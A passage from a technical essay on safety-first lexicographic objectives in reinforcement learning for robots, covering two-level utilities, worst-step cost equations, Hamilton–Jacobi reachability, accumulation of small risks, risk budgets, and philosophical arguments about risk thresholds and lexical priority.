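That assumption, called Safety First, concerns an infinitely bad outcome, such as a fatal accident. For any two lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, mixing p with any positive probability of the bad outcome makes it worse than q, even if p alone is far better than q. The axiom puts avoiding even the tiniest risk of that outcome ahead of the task, which is open to objections of its own.

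If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy Continuity, two entries suffice. A safe outcome has utility (0, v), where v is its ordinary task utility, and the bad outcome has utility (−1, 0). A lottery with probability x of disaster, and average task utility v when no disaster occurs, therefore has the utility

$$\bigl(-x,\;(1-x)\,v\bigr).$$

The agent first minimises the probability of disaster and then, among equally safe lotteries, maximises task utility. Unlike a reward of −∞, this two-level utility still ranks different risks of disaster, but it gives all disasters the same value.

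In an episode, the matrix for a non-terminal event becomes

$$\Gamma(e)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ r(e)&\gamma(e)\end{pmatrix},$$

where r(e) is now the ordinary task reward. The upper left entry has to be 1. A safe event followed by a disaster must have the first entry −1, like any other disaster, and any other multiplier would give a different number. Postponing a disaster therefore gains the agent nothing if it still happens, which removes the incentive to delay harm that a discount factor below 1 creates.

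The lower left entry cancels task rewards when a disaster follows. Suppose a robot earns 5 now, then has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 90 per cent chance of a final reward of 10. The continuation has utility (−0.1, 9). With γ = 1, the reward of 5 adds only 4.5 to the second entry, so the whole episode has utility (−0.1, 13.5). The 13.5 matches a direct calculation, since the robot has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a total of 15.

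### Does a best policy exist?

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal from every starting state and always takes the same action in a given state. They prove this by solving the first level as an ordinary decision process, discarding every action that is not optimal there, and repeating this at the next level with the remaining actions.

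This differs from the constrained Markov decision process, the more common way to handle safety, in which the agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit. The best policy in a constrained process may have to choose its actions at random, and it may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ is less than 1. In the paper's Safety First example, the upper left entry is 1, so the theorem as stated does not cover that example.

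Without the assumption, there may be no best policy. Suppose the first level gives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, no matter when, and the second level gives a penalty of 1 for the battery used in the delivery, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Delivering at step t then gives the totals (1, −0.99ᵗ). Waiting one more step always reduces the battery penalty, but waiting forever gives (0, 0), which is worse than delivering at any step because the first level takes priority. So for every policy that delivers the parcel, there is a better one that delivers it later.

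This cannot happen when the first level is the probability of disaster. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of disaster achievable from state s, and allow only actions that leave the average value of m unchanged. Each state has at least one such action. The average of m after n steps then equals its starting value, and m is 1 once a disaster has happened, so the probability of disaster within n steps is at most that starting value, for every n. Every policy that uses only these actions is therefore as safe as possible, and the second level is an ordinary discounted problem over the same actions. A best policy of the promised kind exists as long as the task's own discount factor is less than 1.

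The two cases differ because an agent that waits forever loses the parcel's reward but does not cause a disaster that it has avoided at every step.

### Infinite totals within a level

Separate totals do not help when a sum diverges. Suppose one route through the warehouse causes a collision every ten steps and another causes one every hundred steps. Without discounting, both safety totals are −∞ over an endless episode. If the software treats them as equal, it compares the routes by their task totals, and a safety-first robot takes the more dangerous route whenever that route is even slightly faster.

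Ord's rule can distinguish between the two routes because each level is now a stream of real numbers. One route has about ω/10 collisions and the other about ω/100, so the robot takes the safer route.

But the rule can also create differences that the designer did not intend. In real arithmetic, harms of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so they tie with a single harm of 1 and the choice depends on task reward. Under Ord's rule, their total is infinitesimally less than 1, and in the lexicographic order that difference outweighs any task reward.

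Another way to keep the totals finite is to consider only tasks that end. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) study robots that must reach a target. For ordinary sums, they make the standard assumptions that at least one policy reaches the target with probability 1 and that every policy that fails to do so has an infinite expected cost. Under these assumptions, the best total is finite. A warehouse robot that works indefinitely has no such target, so this approach doesn't apply to it.

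### Four ways to total the harm

The designer can also change the rule for combining harms within the safety level. This table compares four rules on the same harms, with γ = 0.99 for the discounted sum.

| Harm during an endless episode | Sum | Discounted sum | Worst single step | Any violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 0 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 at step 100 only | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | Yes |
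| 1 at every step | ∞ | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 at step 0 only | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The plain sum and the discounted sum both count repeated harm, but the plain sum can diverge and the discounted sum gives less weight to late harm. The other two rules, which record only the worst step or only whether any violation occurred, don't count repetition, but their values stay finite over an endless episode if the harm at each step stays below a fixed bound. The Safety First utility uses the any-violation rule, since its first entry is minus the probability that a disaster ever occurs.

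The worst-step rule also stops infinitesimal penalties from growing, because the largest of N penalties of size ε is still ε. In the tie-breaking design, option A would return 1 − ε at every horizon, even if the designer kept reward and penalty in a single hyperreal number. The rule would not move the crossing in the safety-first design, because the amount that recurs there is the task reward.

### Planning for the worst step

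The expected sum of penalties obeys a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the present penalty plus the average value of the next state. The expected worst penalty in an episode does not obey an equation of this kind. Suppose the present penalty is 5, and the worst later penalty will be either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The worst penalty of the episode is then either 5 or 10, which averages 7.5. A calculation that kept only the average of the worst later penalty, which is 5, would give max(5, 5) = 5.

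Zhang and colleagues solve this by making the worst cost so far, w, part of the state. If c is the cost of moving from s to s′ by action a, the lowest expected worst cost J satisfies

$$J(s,w)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;J\bigl(s',\max\{w,c(s,a,s')\}\bigr),$$

with J(s, w) = w at the target. The robot has to remember w because the same step can raise the worst cost in one episode and leave it unchanged in another.

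Once the robot has incurred a cost of w, every further step that costs w or less adds nothing. If the only way to the target costs more than w, the robot can circle forever to avoid it. The paper identifies this problem but also claims that repeated use of the equation converges to a unique solution. The solution is not unique when such loops exist. In a state where the robot can stand still at no added cost, the equation sets J to the smaller of J itself and the value of leaving, so any number up to the value of leaving satisfies it.

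To fix this, they limit the episode to H steps and impose a very large cost if the robot misses the deadline. They test this on a grid where most steps have a cost of 20 and two gateways have costs of 30 and 90. The robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring square, the limit is 200 steps, and missing the deadline has a cost of a million. In the path they print, the robot avoids the gateway with cost 90 and enters the one with cost 30 five times. Its worst-step cost remains 30, whereas those five visits alone would add 150 to a summed cost.

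A single path shows that the method can work, but the paper does not report testing a sum-minimising robot on the same grid. The lateness penalty also brings back an ordinary trade-off. The two gateways differ by 60, so the robot would accept the worse one if that lowered its chance of missing the deadline by more than about 60 in a million.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi safety equation

Control engineers had a worst-step measure of safety before reinforcement learning adopted it. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, each state has a safety margin q, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive when the state is safe. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter from then on if it acts as safely as possible. When each action has a certain result s′,

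$$V(s)=\min\bigl\{\,q(s),\;\max_a V(s')\,\bigr\}.$$

A positive V means that the robot can stay safe forever. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* that such values do not add up over the episode, because particular moments determine them.

V is hard to learn. Learning algorithms usually start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly, which works reliably if the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. This update is not a contraction, because if the robot can stand still in a state, the equation allows V to be any number up to q there.

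Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, obtain a contraction by adding a discount factor:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,q(s)+\gamma\min\bigl\{\,q(s),\;\max_a V(s')\,\bigr\}.$$

For the robot that stands still, V = q is now the only solution. The learned results were compared with analytic and numerical solutions, and safe regions were learned for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for systems that also have randomness and worst-case disturbances.

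With any standard discount factor γ below 1, a positive value no longer means that the robot is safe, because the value is also positive when a collision is certain but far enough away. Suppose the robot will unavoidably collide in k steps, and its margin is 1 until the collision and −1 from then on. Working backwards from the collision, the discounted equation gives a present value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is −0.81 when the collision is ten steps away, but it becomes positive at 69 steps. With γ = 0.999, it becomes positive at 693 steps.

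The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the best action under the discounted equation may conflict with the safest one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update that keeps the original boundary between success and failure, and reports close agreement with numerical solutions. For a related problem, in which the agent must reach a goal without first entering a hazard, Sharpless and colleagues cite a proof that the discounted value approaches the true one as γ tends to 1.

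That related problem ignores whatever happens after the agent reaches the goal, so an aircraft could fly into its target airspace and then crash without lowering its score. Sharpless and colleagues therefore require the agent to keep avoiding hazards afterwards. They score an episode by the smaller of its best task reward and its worst safety margin at any step. They first calculate how safe the agent can remain from each state, then cap the reward for reaching a goal state at that number, so the agent gets full credit for a goal only where it can stay safe afterwards.

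They report that their algorithm succeeds more often and is safer and faster than earlier Hamilton–Jacobi methods and methods that weigh reward against a penalty. But the score is the smaller of reward and margin, so when the margin is larger than the reward, a further gain in safety doesn't raise the score. The comparison therefore doesn't test lexicographic priority.

### After the first violation

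A rule that ignores repeated violations can leave an agent with no reason for caution after the first one. Suppose the safety level records only whether a violation has ever occurred, and the robot keeps working after one. At first, the robot will give up any number of deliveries to avoid a collision. Once it has had one, its safety entry is −1 whatever it does, so all its options tie at the safety level and it chooses by task performance alone, even if the fastest route means driving into people.

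The same can happen before any collision if one is bound to occur eventually. If every policy has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision at each step, the probability of a collision in an endless episode is 1 under all of them. A careful policy and a reckless one then have the same safety entry, so task performance determines which ranks higher from the start.

Memorylessness rules out a robot that cares about safety and deliveries before a collision but only about deliveries afterwards. It requires the robot either to keep its ranking of the continuations after the collision or to become indifferent between them. Shakerinava and colleagues derive from this that disasters are terminal, meaning that nothing after them has any value. That is reasonable if the disaster destroys the robot or if someone switches it off. If the robot keeps running, the theory gives it no reason to prefer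 any action over another, even one that would prevent a second death.

Under the worst-step rule, after a harm of 5, the robot still avoids a harm of 6, but further harms of up to 5 add no penalty. A designer can limit this by having the robot consider only the worst harm still to come. Past harms then no longer cancel the penalty for new ones, but if a future harm of 5 is unavoidable, smaller harms before it still add no penalty.

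Adding a level between the worst step and the task addresses repeated harm. The robot would first minimise the worst single harm, then minimise the sum of all harms, and then maximise deliveries. After a harm of 5, it would still avoid a second one, because the sum would increase and no number of deliveries could compensate. But over an endless episode that sum can be infinite for every available policy, and the designer would again need a way to rank infinite totals before comparing policies by deliveries.

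## Do negligible risks, taken one at a time, add up to an unacceptable one?

They do if the episode is long enough and the risk at each step doesn't shrink. The penalties so far were mostly certain, but a robot more often runs a small chance of a collision. Suppose that chance is p at every step, whatever happened before. The robot gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability

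$$(1-p)^{n}.$$

A robot that runs a one-in-a-million risk of collision a million times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision, if the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding a collision every time is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁶), or about 0.37.

Adding the risks gives np = 1, the expected number of collisions. This number can grow without limit, but the probability of at least one collision never exceeds 1. The two are nearly equal while they are small. After a thousand steps, the expected number is 0.001 and the probability is 0.0009995.

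### Infinitesimal risks

Now let the risk at each step be ε. Over any standard number n of steps, the robot avoids a collision with probability at least 1 − nε, which is infinitely close to 1. Over a hyperfinite horizon N = λ/ε, where λ is a positive real number, the logarithm of the survival probability is N ln(1 − ε). For small x, ln(1 − x) lies between −x − x² and −x, so this logarithm lies between −λ − λε and −λ. Hence

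$$(1-\varepsilon)^{\lambda/\varepsilon}\approx e^{-\lambda}.$$

| Horizon N | Expected collisions Nε | Probability of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√ε | √ε | infinitely close to 1 |
| 0.1/ε | 0.1 | about 0.90 |
| 1/ε | 1 | about 0.37 |
| 3/ε | 3 | about 0.05 |
| 1/ε² | 1/ε | infinitesimal |

In the one-off choice, it matters whether every collision is penalised or only the first. Suppose option A gains 1 at the start and then, at each of N steps, has a probability ε of a collision with an ordinary penalty of 1. If every collision counts, A's expected return is 1 − Nε, the same as with certain penalties of ε, and A falls behind option B after 1/ε steps. If only the first collision counts, the expected return is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is positive for every N, so A never falls behind. If the penalty for that first collision is 2 instead of 1, A falls behind after about 0.69/ε steps.

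In the safety-first design, the task reward can outweigh an infinitesimal risk even in a single step. A probability of ε/2 of causing a harm of 1 has an expected penalty of ε/2, and a delivery earns ε, so a robot with a single hyperreal total accepts the risk. A robot with separate totals for safety and the task refuses it, because (−ε/2, 1) ranks below (0, 0).

### The Garden of Eden

Separate totals don't help if two policies have the same probability of ever causing harm. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2024) describes such a tie in an endless task called the Garden of Eden. An agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it permanently the first time it takes a forbidden action. Agent A takes that action with probability 0.0001% at each turn, and agent B with probability 99.999%.

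An agent's expected total after n turns is its probability of not yet having taken the forbidden action, which is 0.999999ⁿ for A and 0.00001ⁿ for B. Both probabilities tend to 0 as n grows, so both agents have a real-valued expected total of 0. Yet A has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the action for a million turns, while B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of avoiding it for even one.

Alexander and Pedersen distinguish the agents by treating each agent's sequence of expected totals as a hyperreal number, as Ord does with running totals. In Ord's notation, A's total is 0.999999^ω and B's is 0.00001^ω. Both are positive infinitesimals, and A's is larger for every free ultrafilter because each entry in A's sequence is larger than the corresponding entry in B's.

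Their wider subject is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected reward over a vast range of computable tasks and gives less weight to tasks that need longer programs. Alexander and Pedersen construct a programming language in which the contributions of all the other tasks cancel for these two agents, so only the Garden of Eden affects their scores. They conjecture that similar ties occur with more familiar languages, but acknowledge that these are hard to demonstrate. The lesson for safety doesn't depend on that conjecture, because the agents already tie in the Garden of Eden alone.

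If the forbidden action is a disaster, A and B also tie under the Safety First axiom, with a safety entry of −1 each. The hyperreal measure changes the entries to −1 + 0.999999^ω and −1 + 0.00001^ω, so A ranks higher no matter how well B performs the task. But this ranking requires keeping the safety and task totals separate. If they were combined into a single hyperreal total with ε = 1/ω, one delivery would outweigh the difference in safety, because 0.999999^ω is infinitely smaller than 1/ω.

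The measure also gives strange results when risks change over time. Suppose one robot runs no risk for its first billion steps and a risk of 0.5 at every step after that, while a second runs a risk of 0.4 at every step from the start. Their survival probabilities are 0.5^(ω − 10⁹) and 0.6^ω, and the second is infinitely larger. The measure therefore ranks the second robot higher, although it will probably have an accident within two steps and the first robot is safer in every episode shorter than about 3.8 billion steps. Alexander and Pedersen defend their ranking of A over B partly by pointing out that real agents run for some unknown finite time, and A does better whatever that time is. That defence doesn't apply here, because neither robot is safer for every finite episode length.

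### Discounted survival

Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge that discounting would also separate the agents, but note that Legg and Hutter had reasons not to discount. If an agent takes the forbidden action with probability q at each turn, its discounted expected total is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}.$$

With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.9999 for A and 0.01 for B. It is also the probability that an agent avoids the forbidden action in an episode that has a 1 per cent chance of ending before each turn.

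*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of average as a safety constraint and distinguishes it from safety at every time step. A policy can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous over a long episode. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a violation risk of 10⁻⁵ per step, average survival is about 0.99901, which meets a requirement of 0.999. Over a million steps, the probability of no violation is only about 0.00005.

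When the risk ε is infinitesimal, discounted survival again depends on how δ compares with ε. For a standard γ, it is infinitely close to 1. When δ = ε, it is infinitely close to 1/2, because the episode is about as likely to end before the first violation as after it.

### Dividing a risk budget

A designer can instead limit the risk over the whole episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to stay within a safe set over its entire horizon with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 0.999, the episode has a risk budget of 0.001, which the designer must divide among the steps.

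*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent. If the risks allowed at each step add up to 0.001 or less, the risk for the whole episode is therefore at most 0.001.

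*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams with the concept of risk allocation, and compares it to dividing a limited resource. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams consider controllers that face disturbances of unlimited size, so no plan can reduce the risk to zero. If a total allowed risk of 0.001 is divided equally over a thousand steps, each step gets 10⁻⁶. But a warehouse robot may avoid a long detour by allocating 0.0009 to crossing a busy aisle and dividing the remaining 0.0001 among the other steps.

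Boole's inequality only slightly overestimates the total risk when the individual risks are small and independent. It can overestimate it greatly when violations tend to occur together. For example, if a sensor fault with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would cause a collision at every one of a thousand steps, and there would be no collisions without it, the risks at each step sum to 10⁻³, but the true risk for the episode is only 10⁻⁶.

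Under a fixed limit per step, the total risk allowed grows with the length of the episode. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on total risk that grows in proportion to time, so it eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A robot that runs an independent risk of 0.001 at each step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. The risk allowed per hour also depends on how often the controller acts. A limit of 10⁻⁶ per decision allows a total of 0.0036 an hour at one decision a second, and 0.036 at ten decisions a second.

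A robot that replans as it goes must keep track of the risks it has already taken. If it gives each new plan a fresh budget of 0.001, the total risk allowed again grows without limit. The algorithm in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) subtracts the risk it uses at each step and switches to a safe contingency plan if too little remains. But it also adds a fixed amount to the budget after each step. With an initial budget of 0.001 and a refill of 10⁻⁶, the total allowance is 0.002 after a thousand steps and 1.001 after a million, which no longer limits the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. Without the refill, the total stays within 0.001, but the robot may use up its budget and have to stop work.

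For an endless episode, the allowances must shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. The designer could allow half the budget at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on. With a budget of 0.001, the allowance at the twentieth step is then below one in a billion. A slower schedule, which gives step t a fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) of the budget, reaches about one in a billion at step 1,000. Neither schedule works if the robot can't reduce its risk at each step below some fixed positive number, since its probability of surviving forever is then zero.

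*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) studies limits on the risk over an endless episode and assumes that the agent can meet them from at least some starting states. The problem is still difficult, because the best policy may have to choose actions at random and take past states into account.

By the transfer principle, Boole's inequality also holds when the number of steps, N, is hyperfinite, so limiting the risk at each step to 0.001/N keeps the total risk within 0.001. If the limit per step is a fixed ε chosen before N, the total is guaranteed to stay within 0.001 only when N is at most 0.001/ε.

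### A threshold that permits each act and forbids the pair

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should add up its risks in this way. The dispute began with absolutist theories, which hold that certain acts are wrong however much good they do. Such a theory needs a rule for acts that only might be of the forbidden kind. One candidate is to forbid an act if the probability that it is of that kind is above a threshold t, and otherwise to accept that its benefits can justify it.

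Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that a threshold can permit each of two acts and forbid the pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out their example. Two skiers are about to trigger separate avalanches that will each kill ten people, and you can stop each only by shooting him. The absolutist theory in the example permits you to kill a deliberate attacker but never someone unaware of the danger he poses. Each skier has an independent probability p of being unaware.

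Suppose the threshold t is 0.10 and the probability p that each skier is unaware is 0.09. Either shot alone is below the threshold, so you may shoot either skier. But the probability that at least one of them is unaware is 2p − p², or about 0.17, so you may not shoot both. You could reply that each shot should be judged separately, but Jackson and Smith then suppose that you can hit both skiers with one bullet, which leaves only one act to judge. It is hard to believe that using two bullets instead of one makes the killings permissible.

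For a robot, each shot corresponds to a step and the pair to a policy. The same threshold can give opposite verdicts on identical behaviour when applied to steps and to policies. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves a more general result about theories that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. No such theory can at once give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, absolutely forbid some acts that are not certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts and sequences alike, because permitted risks can always add up to a forbidden one. He argues that absolutists can avoid this problem by comparing each act with the available alternatives.

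Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice separately. On this view, a sequence has no risk level to compare with the threshold, and it is permissible if each of its choices is. Even shooting both skiers with a single bullet can count as two choices, if you could have shot either one alone. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice, and its full risk counts. Tarsney concedes that this makes the verdict depend on whether you could shoot the skiers separately, which is counterintuitive.

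This leads to a conflict between the robot and its designer. In the simplest cases, Tarsney derives a threshold of 0.5. A robot that can choose afresh at every step may run a risk of 10⁻⁶ each time, even for a million steps. A designer who can only deploy or withhold the robot's fixed policy faces a single choice with a total risk of 0.63, which is above the threshold. The designer's perspective seems the right one for judging a policy, since the designer can foresee the whole series of risks and prevent it.

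Tarsney also describes a problem with refusing to combine risks. Suppose an agent is permitted to run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If it is permitted to do this a thousand times, with different people, and does so, the probability that it kills someone is about 0.99996. A chain of similar cases then puts pressure on absolutists to accept killing ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks they should reject the step in the chain that replaces a thousand separate choices with a single choice.

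### A separate limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that the threshold should apply to each person separately. If the prohibition rests on what an individual may object to, each skier can object only to his own risk of being wrongly killed. That risk is below the threshold for each skier, so you may shoot both, whether you use one bullet or two.

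This reply requires the designer to add up each person's risks over the whole policy. If a robot passes a different worker at each of a million steps, with a risk of 10⁻⁶ each time, no worker faces more than a one-in-a-million risk. The policy is then acceptable under any threshold above that, although it will probably injure someone. If the robot passes the same worker every time, that worker's risk is 0.63, which exceeds any reasonable threshold. Two steps that are acceptable separately can therefore be unacceptable together if they endanger the same person.

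In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) makes this objection and adds another about the number of victims. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and kill its million inhabitants. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent, so a threshold applied to each person separately forbids the shooting but permits the attack on the city, which is certain to kill a million people.

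The objection defeats a rule that uses only the individual threshold, but it does less damage to one that limits both each person's risk and the expected number of victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division among contractualists, who test moral rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Some consider each person's prospects in advance, which favours a policy that spreads tiny risks widely, while others consider the outcome and must justify the policy to the worker it injures.

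### Huemer's case against lexical priority

Huemer extends the problem to every theory in which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. He identifies three ways such a theory can treat a risk of violating the higher reason.

**Tolerating no risk** would forbid almost everything, because almost every act has some chance of violating almost any rule. A lexicographic agent can still act, because it chooses the least risky option available. But a lexicographic warehouse robot will stay parked if parking lowers the risk by even one in a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the lexicographic approach implausibly fanatical for this reason.

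If any risk short of certainty is tolerable, the priority almost never applies. A million steps, each with an independent risk of 10⁻⁶, have about a 0.63 probability of at least one violation. This view permits them, along with any longer finite episode, because the probability stays below 1. Over an endless episode, the real-valued probability of a violation is exactly 1, so the view forbids the whole policy while permitting every finite part of it. With hyperreal probabilities, the probability of avoiding a violation remains positive, so the view permits the endless policy too.

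Setting a threshold for acceptable risk conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not the agent performs the other, performing both should be appropriate too.

One could save the threshold by applying it to sequences of acts, so that an act becomes wrong once earlier acts have used up the permitted risk. Huemer objects that this rule would forbid almost any working justice system. Even if courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. If each juror had a separate risk allowance, jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof because of their earlier verdicts.

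Engineers who use risk budgets accept this kind of consequence. A robot that has used up its budget must refuse a risk that an identical robot with an unused budget may take. That seems odd as a moral rule for jurors, but it is a reasonable way to enforce a designer's limit for one episode. It doesn't settle how much activity one limit should cover. If a thousand robots each use up a collision risk budget of 0.001, and their risks are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them collides.

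Another proposal is to ignore risks that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this lets absolutist theories give guidance under risk. But whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on whether the cut-off applies to each step or to the whole policy. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁵, a robot that examines each step separately ignores a million risks of 10⁻⁶, while a designer who examines the whole policy finds a risk of 0.63.

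Huemer solves the problem by abandoning lexical priority. If a violation has a finite weight W, a probability p of that violation has a weight of pW. If each collision has a weight of 1,000, a risk of 10⁻⁶ has a weight of 0.001, and a million such risks have a total weight of 1,000. A policy in which every step brings a benefit greater than 0.001 is then worthwhile as a whole, so the verdicts on steps and policies agree. They agree only if every collision counts. If only the first one did, the million risks would have a total weight of about 632.

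Expected harms add up consistently under lexicographic priority too, since each entry is a sum. The conflict between judging single steps and judging whole policies therefore comes from the threshold, not from the priority itself. Lexicographic priority avoids this conflict but rules out every avoidable risk, however great the benefit, while Huemer's weights avoid it by letting a large enough benefit justify any risk.

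The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that works like a collision penalty larger than the maximum task reward. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, no benefit justifies a certain killing, but a large enough benefit justifies a risk of up to 10 per cent. A robot with a risk of 10⁻⁶ per step reaches a cumulative risk of 10 per cent after about 105,000 steps.

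## What happens when a small real number stands in for the infinitesimal?

If a small real weight w replaces ε, the intended ranking survives as long as w is small enough for the episode. Reinforcement-learning software works with ordinary numbers, so designers rank two aims with either such a weight or, equivalently, a very large penalty. If w is too large, the lower level can add up and outweigh the higher one, and if w is too small, the computer rounds it away.

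### How small the weight has to be

Take the tie-breaking reward r − wc, with costs c between 0 and c_max at each step. A policy then scores its discounted task value minus w times its discounted cost, and that cost is at most c_max/(1 − γ). A process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which assign one fixed action to each state. So there is a smallest non-zero gap between their task values, which we can call G. If one policy does better at the task than another, it leads by at least G, and the costs can reduce that lead by at most wc_max/(1 − γ). The intended ranking therefore holds whenever

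$$\frac{w\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}<G .$$

If two policies earn the same task reward, the one with the lower safety penalty scores higher, as intended. In the safety-first design, G is the smallest non-zero gap in discounted harm, and c_max is the largest task reward per step.

Over n undiscounted steps the condition becomes

$$w\,n\,c_{\max}<G_n ,$$

where G_n is the smallest non-zero gap at that horizon, and the policies may now also depend on the step number. In the one-off choice, both G and c_max are 1, so w must be below 1 − γ with discounting and below 1/n without it.

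As with ε and an infinite horizon, it matters whether the weight or the horizon is chosen first. If the designer knows the number of steps n in advance, a weight of 1/(2n) preserves the ranking in the one-off choice, but no fixed weight w preserves it beyond 1/w steps. An infinitesimal ε preserves it for every standard horizon. With discounting, the same difference depends on the order in which the limits are taken.

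The condition covers only deterministic policies, which is enough for finding the best policy because an ordinary discounted process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. It isn't enough for ranking all policies, because a policy that randomises between two others can be worse than the better one by an arbitrarily small amount, so no positive w is small enough to rank every pair correctly. A single-number reward can therefore find the best policy in a known environment even where, as Shakerinava and colleagues prove, it cannot represent the preferences themselves.

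Suppose two routes differ in collision risk by one in a million, a collision has a penalty of 1, and the robot can earn up to 1 unit of task reward at each of 1,000 steps. A designer who puts safety first then needs the weight on task reward, w, to be below 10⁻⁹.

Finding G is also hard, because with 100 states and four actions in each, there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies to compare. A designer can calculate a safe lower bound instead, but it may be extremely small. Suppose γ, the probabilities and the higher-level rewards all have two decimal places. A policy's values solve one linear equation per state, so with S states each value is a fraction whose denominator is below 20,000ˢ. Two different fractions differ by at least 1 divided by the product of their denominators. For ten states, this guarantees only that G is above about 10⁻⁸⁶. G is usually far larger, but the designer can't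 rely on that without examining the policies.

### Penalties calculated from the task

Some methods avoid comparing policies by deriving the penalty from a few properties of the task. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a car that is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. They assume that from any such state a violation follows within H steps, and that the agent then receives −C at every step forever. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the dynamics are deterministic, the best policy always acts safely when

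$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10, and about 23,000 if H is 1,000. The required penalty grows with H because discounting shrinks a harm that comes H steps after the decision that caused it.

The formula has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), although the episode never ends. The penalty recurs at every step after the violation, as the task reward does, so the two totals grow together. For a fixed H, the required C falls as γ approaches 1. Thomas and colleagues ran tests on simulated walking and running robots, with γ = 0.99 and predictions ten steps ahead. They report returns comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations.

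A one-off penalty has to grow with the length of the episode. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study undiscounted tasks that stop when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Let L be the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, and let q be the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. (It has to be the smallest non-zero difference, or two equally safe routes would make q zero.) Their threshold for the size of the penalty is

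$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{L}{q}.$$

This is the condition for n undiscounted steps, with L in place of n and q in place of the gap. If rewards run from −0.1 to 1 and L is 100, the penalty must exceed 110 when q is 1 and 11,000 when q is 0.01.

The paper also states that any penalty below the threshold makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the rewards. This claim is too strong, because an agent whose safest route is also its most rewarding needs no penalty. The threshold is better read as a penalty that suffices even when the individual rewards are unknown.

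Since L and q are hard to measure, the algorithm in *ROSARL* estimates the penalty during training from the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. The designer does not have to choose a number, but where outcomes are uncertain, the agent raises its penalty gradually, each time it enters an unsafe state by accident. Such accidents are acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a real warehouse.

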